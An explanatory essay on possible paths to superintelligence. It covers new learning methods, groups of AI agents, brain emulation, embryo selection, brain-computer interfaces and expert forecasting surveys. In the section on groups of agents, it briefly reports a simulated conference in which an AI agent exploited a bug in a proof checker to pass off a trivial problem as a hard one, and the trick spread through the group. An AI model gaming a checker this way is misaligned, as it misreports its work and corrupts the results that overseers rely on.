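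David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argued for **learning from experience** in a 2025 essay. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from measured results instead of human ratings. A health agent, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then learned from 100 million that it generated itself. But health advice is harder to learn from than proofs, because its results may take years to appear and a good heart rate is not the same as good health, while a proof checker gives immediate results and rarely accepts a wrong proof. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which the Financial Times reported in February 2026 was raising about $1 billion.

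LeCun's **world models** turn each scene in a video into a short summary and predict the next summary instead of every pixel, so they can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. To plan, a model predicts the results of possible actions and picks the ones that bring it closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on, learned from more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them in place 65 to 80 percent of the time. Meta also reported that the best video models did little better than chance at telling physically possible scenes from impossible ones, which people find easy.

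LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Epoch AI's list of scored models up to July includes nothing from AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence. The list provides little evidence about robots, since its scores rely mostly on tests for language models, but neither approach has yet produced a general system that rivals language models.

**Continual learning** addresses a clear weakness in language models. Their settings normally stay fixed after release, so they can take notes but can't absorb a new skill as an employee does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports results from a complex board game which suggest that AI systems struggle to improve at a task through repeated attempts. There is some evidence of progress. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 came out well ahead in July on the third ARC test, which uses unfamiliar video games.

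Changing the settings after release is harder, because new learning tends to overwrite old. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write study material from a text and then train on that material. When the model answered questions about the text without being able to see it, its score rose from 33 to 47 percent. But after studying a series of texts this way, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

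**Brain-inspired designs** no longer face an obvious shortage of computing power. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many operations as a brain performs in 30 years, if Carlsmith's favoured estimate is right. It is still hard to know which features of the brain to copy. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence reported that a tiny network with fast and slow parts, modelled on the brain, scored 40 percent on the first ARC test. The organisation behind the test measured 32 percent on its hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small network. But it found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well in the same set-up. Most of the gain came from repeatedly refining the answer rather than from the brain-like design.

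The best evidence for new learning methods comes from reasoning models. An analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranks them as an advance on the scale of the transformer, at least on some tests. Their arrival also coincided with the jump in progress on the ECI from 6 to 14 points a year. A change of method can therefore speed up progress a great deal, although this one built on the current paradigm of language models instead of replacing it.

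### Groups of agents

Copying alone could make a group of human-level agents very large. Suppose a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 100 days and produces a model that needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token. The same chips could then generate about 29 million tokens a second, enough for almost 3 million copies that each produce 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even a tenth as many copies would far exceed the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's yardstick.

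Developers can also run fewer copies at higher speed. If 30,000 copies each thought 100 times as fast as a person, each could do ten years of human thinking in about five weeks. Copies are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

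Specialisation has contributed less so far. Human organisations benefit from members who know different things, but most AI teams consist of the same model with different instructions. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If five agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time, but voting adds nothing if they all make the same errors. Genewein and colleagues conclude that today's gains often come from working in parallel, but leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from diversity.

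Whether a group of AI agents helps depends on the task. In 2025 Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 working alone on research questions with the same model directing several Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Later that year Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures while keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model trained to divide work among up to 100 agents.

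| Task | Experiment | Effect of using a group |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Anthropic, 2025 | 90% better |
| Financial analysis | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 81% better with a coordinator |
| Web browsing | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 9% better with agents as equals |
| Step-by-step planning in Minecraft | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 39 to 70% worse |
| Broad web searches | Moonshot, 2026 | Up to 4.5 times faster |

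Anthropic's groups used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of their gain probably came from the extra computation, not from the division of labour. Kim and colleagues' comparison is fairer, and it shows why planning suffers. Each step of a plan depends on the one before, so the agents gain nothing from working at the same time, and they use part of their token budget on messages.

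Both situations arose in a project at Anthropic in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. They produced about 100,000 lines for around $20,000. As long as there were many separate tests to pass, each copy could work on a different one. Once the remaining job was compiling the Linux operating system, all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so each copy worked on a different part of the problem.

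The same problem could limit much larger groups. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that difficulty dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers. People developed their methods for this over centuries. AI agents can share information much faster, and developers have only recently begun to train them for teamwork, so today's losses may not last.

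Groups can also spread bad solutions as quickly as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A group that can't keep false results out of its shared work may become less reliable as it grows.

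### Shared evidence and shared computers

Some of the most impressive results are evidence for several paths at once, so it would be a mistake to count them separately for each. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work in total. It also used a model whose ability came from scaling and reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't shown how far one agent would have got with the same computation, so outsiders can't tell how much using a group contributed.

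Progress on one path can also make another less useful. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helped little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Better models may therefore make groups unnecessary for today's tasks but worthwhile for harder ones that no agent could attempt before.

The three paths also compete for the same chips, which a company can use to train a larger model, test a new method or run more agents. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Better software and chip designs help somewhat. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. But new methods start at a disadvantage. The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised would pay for about nine days of computing at Anthropic's current rate of spending.

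## Evidence on the biological paths

If progress in neural networks stalled, the argument that many paths lead to superintelligence would depend heavily on paths that start from human brains. Engineers might copy a brain into a computer, parents might select embryos for intelligence, or surgeons might connect brains to machines.

### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation has three steps: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. To scan a brain in enough detail, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section and finds the synapses (the connections between neurons), and people correct its mistakes. Finally, a computer runs equations for all the neurons at once, with a real or simulated body to supply sensations and carry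 out movements.

Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. Researchers have to guess these or work them out from recordings of living brains.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

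### From worms to mice

The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of it, though the best models crawl realistically and respond to simple sensory cues. Researchers lack data, not computing power. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, but the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, because a crawling worm is hard to track. Wiring is also a poor guide to activity. When Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from the map's predictions, partly because some chemical signals travel outside the synapses.

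The most impressive results come from fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated about 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain, using the same simple equation for each one. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly, and a similar test worked for grooming.

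In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced "91% behavior accuracy". According to the company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain model steers the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The simulated fly can find food, groom and eat, but its vision hardly affects its behavior, and learning and hunger are largely missing.

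Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Realistic walking therefore isn't evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. The feeding and grooming results are better evidence, because Shiu's original model had no trained controller that could make up for errors in the wiring.

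Brain maps are still improving. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research centre released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026).

Researchers have simulated far more of the mammalian brain than they have mapped. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports a model of a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the researchers reconstructed the model's wiring from less detailed data. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips. The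 group estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and included far fewer synapses than a real brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed.

| Brain | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | What simulations have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | Crawling, simple responses to cues |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 to 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Feeding and grooming circuits |
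| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Electrical activity, no behaviour |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Electrical activity, no behaviour |

### Cost and timing

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, researchers would need to cut the cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons thinks the trend is promising. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust put the cost of checking a mouse map by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion, but Google has since released software that reduces this work about 80-fold. Another new method swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so researchers can see the synapses with cheaper light microscopes.

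Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that works, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. Even the optimistic figure assumes that prices keep falling, because his simple extrapolation from a mouse puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion.

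Recording living brains may be a bigger problem than money. Researchers can take as long as they need to map a dead brain, but they can record only a small part of a living mammal's brain at the level of single neurons. They will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons calls speculative.

Learning is even harder to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with help from Claude, notes that most simulations keep the strength of each synapse fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form memories. To find the rules for how synapses change, researchers might grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine the results. By the memo's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost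 $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Whole brain emulation is probably most likely to fail at learning, because intelligence depends on it and nobody has yet emulated it even in a worm.

### From one emulation to superintelligence

An emulation could get past the human level through speed and copying. A thousand copies of a good scientist, running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand years of scientific work every year. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that an uploaded person would gain great power by modifying their own mind.

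The LessWrong memo gives much less optimistic estimates for early emulations. It estimates that one detailed emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. Speed would also be limited, because the chips must exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. They would have 20 microseconds per step at five times human speed, but only 10 microseconds at ten times human speed, which is less than the arithmetic alone takes.

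On these figures, 6,000 emulations at five times human speed could do as much work as 30,000 people, roughly the size of the group in DeepMind's yardstick for superintelligence. At 20,000 chips each, they would need 120 million chips, compared with the memo's forecast of a world total equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. Chips should be far more plentiful by the 2040s, and simpler emulations might need far fewer. If Carlsmith's favoured figure of 10^15 operations a second is enough, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for one mind. But someone would have to discover which details of the brain to leave out, and anyone who knew that might be able to build a better AI directly.

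### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection relies on differences between siblings. A couple using IVF creates several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a program adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ is

15 × r × m/√2

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and r is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ. The number m is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. Dividing by √2 reflects the fact that siblings' genetic scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

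If a couple has ten embryos (m = 1.54) and the score explains 10 percent of the variation in IQ (r ≈ 0.32), the expected gain is 15 × 0.32 × 1.54/1.41, or about 5 points. With a hundred embryos, m rises only to 2.51, so the gain from each extra embryo soon becomes small.

Shulman and Bostrom published much higher estimates in 2014 because they asked what selection could achieve once scientists could read all the relevant additive genetic variation, meaning the effects that add together. Their figures correspond to a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ. The best real scores explained far less. James Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that theirs explained 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive performance. Part of that association comes from the family, since parents with high scores also tend to provide different homes. Embryos from one couple would share the same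 home, so that part would not help in choosing among them. Aysu Okbay and colleagues found in 2022 that only about half of the association between a genetic score for education and traits such as schooling remained once they accounted for the parents' genes.

| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | Score that explains 10% | Same score, if half the association is direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
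| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that embryo selection with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though results would vary widely between individual children. Actual gains would be smaller because most couples have few usable embryos and many transfers fail.

Companies sell the service anyway. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000, and that its managers claimed a gain of more than six IQ points. By the formula above, a six-point gain requires a score that explains about 5 percent of the variation if parents choose among 100 embryos, which is plausible, but almost 14 percent if they choose among ten. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 and Herasight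 up to $50,000 for testing that included IQ predictions.

Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that genetic scores work less well within families and for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. They also noted that selecting embryos for education can raise the risk of bipolar disorder. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering this kind of embryo selection as a clinical service for now.

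Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use them to make new embryos, and repeat, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would gain up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016 and bred healthy pups from them, but by 2025 nobody had done the same with human cells.

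### Hsu's argument

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who has worked on genetic prediction, argued in 2014 that human genes could produce intelligence far above the present range. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each have a version that slightly raises intelligence, and everyone has an even chance of inheriting it at each place. The average person has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, which Hsu concluded would mean an IQ above 1,000, at least in a rough sense. Nobody like this has been born, because chance almost never produces a total more than six or seven standard deviations from the mean.

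Breeders have pushed animals' traits far outside their original range this way. In a 2014 experiment, a modern breed of chicken weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed given the same feed. But fast-growing chickens suffer from heart and leg problems, and a brain might fail in similar ways if selection pushed it far enough.

Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up however many a person has. Studies support this within the normal range, where people differ by a few standard deviations, but they can't test it at 100 standard deviations. For example, a variant that helps by making neurons more excitable might cause seizures when combined with a thousand others that do the same. The wiring and energy limits that Hofman and Fox describe would also apply, and an IQ of 1,000 has no defined meaning.

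Even if 90 percent of Hsu's range is an illusion, ten standard deviations remain, which is well beyond anyone who has ever lived. Hsu's argument is therefore good evidence that the best human minds so far are not at the ceiling even for human brains, but weak evidence that selection could produce superintelligence, which has to outperform tens of thousands of experts together.

### Connecting brains to computers

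Brain-computer interfaces have improved quickly as medical devices. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2025 that a man who had lost most of his speech to ALS had used an implant to communicate at home for thousands of hours, at about 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink's first patient controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second in 2024, and the company reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. Paradromics announced more than 200 bits a second in sheep in 2025, but that test measured how well a computer could identify sounds from the animals' brain activity, not how fast a sheep could communicate.

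These devices mostly restore lost abilities. The closest thing to an enhancement is a 2018 experiment in which Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients in patterns based on their own brain activity. This improved the patients' performance on memory tests by about 35 percent. Many of them had memory problems, so the result doesn't show that an implant can take a healthy person beyond the normal range.

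A faster connection between brain and computer might not make anyone much more intelligent. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in far more. If thinking itself is the bottleneck, a faster connection would carry little extra information out of the brain. People can also read an AI's answers on a screen without surgery. An implant could matter more if the computer did much of the thinking, but the computer would then supply most of the superintelligence.

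### What the biological paths add

Over the next 20 years, these paths add very little to the probability of superintelligence. Suppose the machine paths have an 80 percent chance of success by 2050 and emulation has an independent 10 percent chance, which is generous given Schons's error bars. Emulation would raise the total by 2 percentage points, because it matters only in the 20 percent of cases where the machine paths fail. AI good enough to speed up emulation research would probably be close to superintelligence already. The LessWrong memo estimates that even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take at least about a year of laboratory work.

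Emulation could matter more if governments halted AI but allowed brain research. The memo gives about a 1 percent chance that the world both coordinates on such a halt and finds emulations useful during it. Emulation is a more valuable backup over a century or more, since it might still work if AI researchers never discovered what their systems lacked.

Embryo selection adds almost nothing directly, but it could produce more exceptional researchers. If a whole generation gained 5 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 percent. But that would require nearly all parents to use IVF, and the children would have to grow up before they could do research. Brain-computer interfaces add the least, because nobody has shown that they can raise a healthy person's intelligence.

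## What experts expect

Surveys that ask when AI will overtake people are hard to interpret because each forecast combines guesses about every path to superintelligence, about money and politics, and about any ceiling on intelligence. A researcher who gives a late date might expect a ceiling, slow progress or a government ban.

### The AI Impacts survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered most of them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) answered.

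The researchers defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". This is a higher standard than AGI, which only has to match a typical person on most tasks. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers don't account for wars and many of Chalmers's other defeaters. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the previous survey, a little over a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

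About 300 respondents also read an argument that once AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he adds that others may disagree. Many AI researchers evidently take a similar hypothesis seriously, although faster technological progress is a weaker claim than AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

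The table gives the median answers to two further questions.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The last row shows the survey question most relevant to a plateau. A respondent who gives vastly better AI a 60 percent chance can give at most 40 percent to a ceiling near the human level, and that 40 percent also has to cover slow progress and deliberate halts. But the question also counted machines that were vastly cheaper than people without being more capable, so a respondent who expected ability to level off could still have given a high number.

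Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked a clearer question in 2012 and 2013. Once machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, how likely were they to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years? The median answer was 75 percent, from 170 respondents, about 31 percent of those invited. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the respondents were among the 100 most cited AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on AGI, the group most willing to answer. The median among the 29 was 50 percent, but even that is hard to reconcile with a confident belief in a low ceiling on intelligence.

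### Doubts about current methods

In a survey for a 2025 panel report from AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This result is often cited as evidence that researchers don't expect AGI, though the question was about scaling current approaches. The survey had 475 participants, 67 percent of them academics and 53 percent in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

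These respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but they weren't asked whether other methods would. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20 percent chance and, if it fails, gives some new method a 75 percent chance of eventually succeeding. That researcher would answer "unlikely" but put the total chance of AGI at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80 percent. LeCun and Sutton could have given the same answer while expecting machines to surpass people.

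The result weakens the case that superintelligence will arrive soon. If the 76 percent are right, AGI depends on a method that nobody has yet shown to work, and the date of such a discovery is very hard to predict. But "current approaches" now means something different from what it meant when the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were new then, and developers spent far less on reinforcement learning than they do now.

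### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly since 2025. This makes it easier to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people were asked. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists (63) or worked in industry (57), and the rest were economists (60) and researchers at policy think tanks (97). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, found that most forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies had claimed about superintelligence.

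The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026, which asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's definition, AGI must be a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

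The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the typical expert's estimate would reach 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

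In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, around 30 superforecasters gave about a 20 percent chance that Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75 percent chance that he would by 2100. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the chance superforecasters give for 2050 seems to have doubled since then, while the chance they give for 2100 has hardly changed.

The 2026 survey also included several questions for all three groups. Two were about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80 percent time horizon of three hours means that an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert three hours. Another used a scale of technologies' impact on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

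| Median or mean forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040, on the 10-level scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public expected the slowest progress on every question, but this isn't always the case. In the 2017 study of expert and non-expert opinion, non-experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, more than 20 years earlier than the experts' date.

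Experts gave an 11 percent chance that AI would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5 percent. Superintelligence would probably be at that level once people had put it to use, so these answers suggest that most of the panel considers superintelligence by 2040 possible but unlikely.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. All three groups had expected about that much progress by the end of the year. Other forecasts have been wrong by decades.

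| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | AI researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | Reached in July 2025 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, 2023 | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |

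*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first AI Impacts survey, which produced the laundry forecast. In 2022 a robot that set a speed record folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour. When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023, researchers still thought the laundry milestone was years away.

Forecasts of when AI would solve a major mathematics problem became less accurate as the event approached. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after that forecast. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, had given such a result a 7 percent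 chance by the end of 2027.

Todd also compared LEAP forecasts with events and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all been too cautious about FrontierMath, competitive programming and AI companies' revenue. His own forecast for FrontierMath, 32 percent by the end of 2026, was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

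AI progress in 2025 was slower than some forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research becoming fully automated and leading to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to about 75 percent.

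Knowledge of AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions covering AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

Researchers underestimated AI progress most in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and overestimated it in laundry, which requires handling physical objects. Their 25-year error on mathematics therefore doesn't justify moving every AGI date 25 years earlier. But a late median date is poor evidence of a real obstacle, since researchers once placed famous open problems decades away when nothing fundamental prevented AI from solving them.

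### Wording and selection

Small changes in a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some experts when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The 50 percent date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Forecasts reached 50 percent in 17 years when experts named a year for a given probability, and in 34 years when they gave a probability for a given year. The published date of 2047 averages the two methods, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

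LEAP's early results had a similar problem, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. But it had asked experts what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as one who thought the scenario had a 23 percent chance. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

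People who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. To limit this, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so inviting people from a different mix of countries would also have produced a different date.

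### Shared opinions

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same news and one another's work. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters and finds that they tend to move together. They moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

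*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the recent shift in forecasts comes from an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The AI Impacts date of 2047 was 24 years away when researchers gave it, and so was the LEAP date of 2050. But the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away, so the habit can't explain the whole shift.

Forecasts shifted together again in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive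 tasks by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also lists many sceptics. If several people change their forecasts because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only how fast AI research is going. Progress in other fields might depend on data that AI systems can't collect quickly. He argues that METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who already expected AI to hit a ceiling before it became superintelligent.

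None of these surveys included a direct question about whether such a ceiling exists. A better question would be how likely it is that AI still couldn't outperform large groups of experts after AGI had been built and research had continued undisturbed for another century. The answers would depend much less on timing and politics, but they still wouldn't separate a ceiling on intelligence from the difficulty of getting near it.
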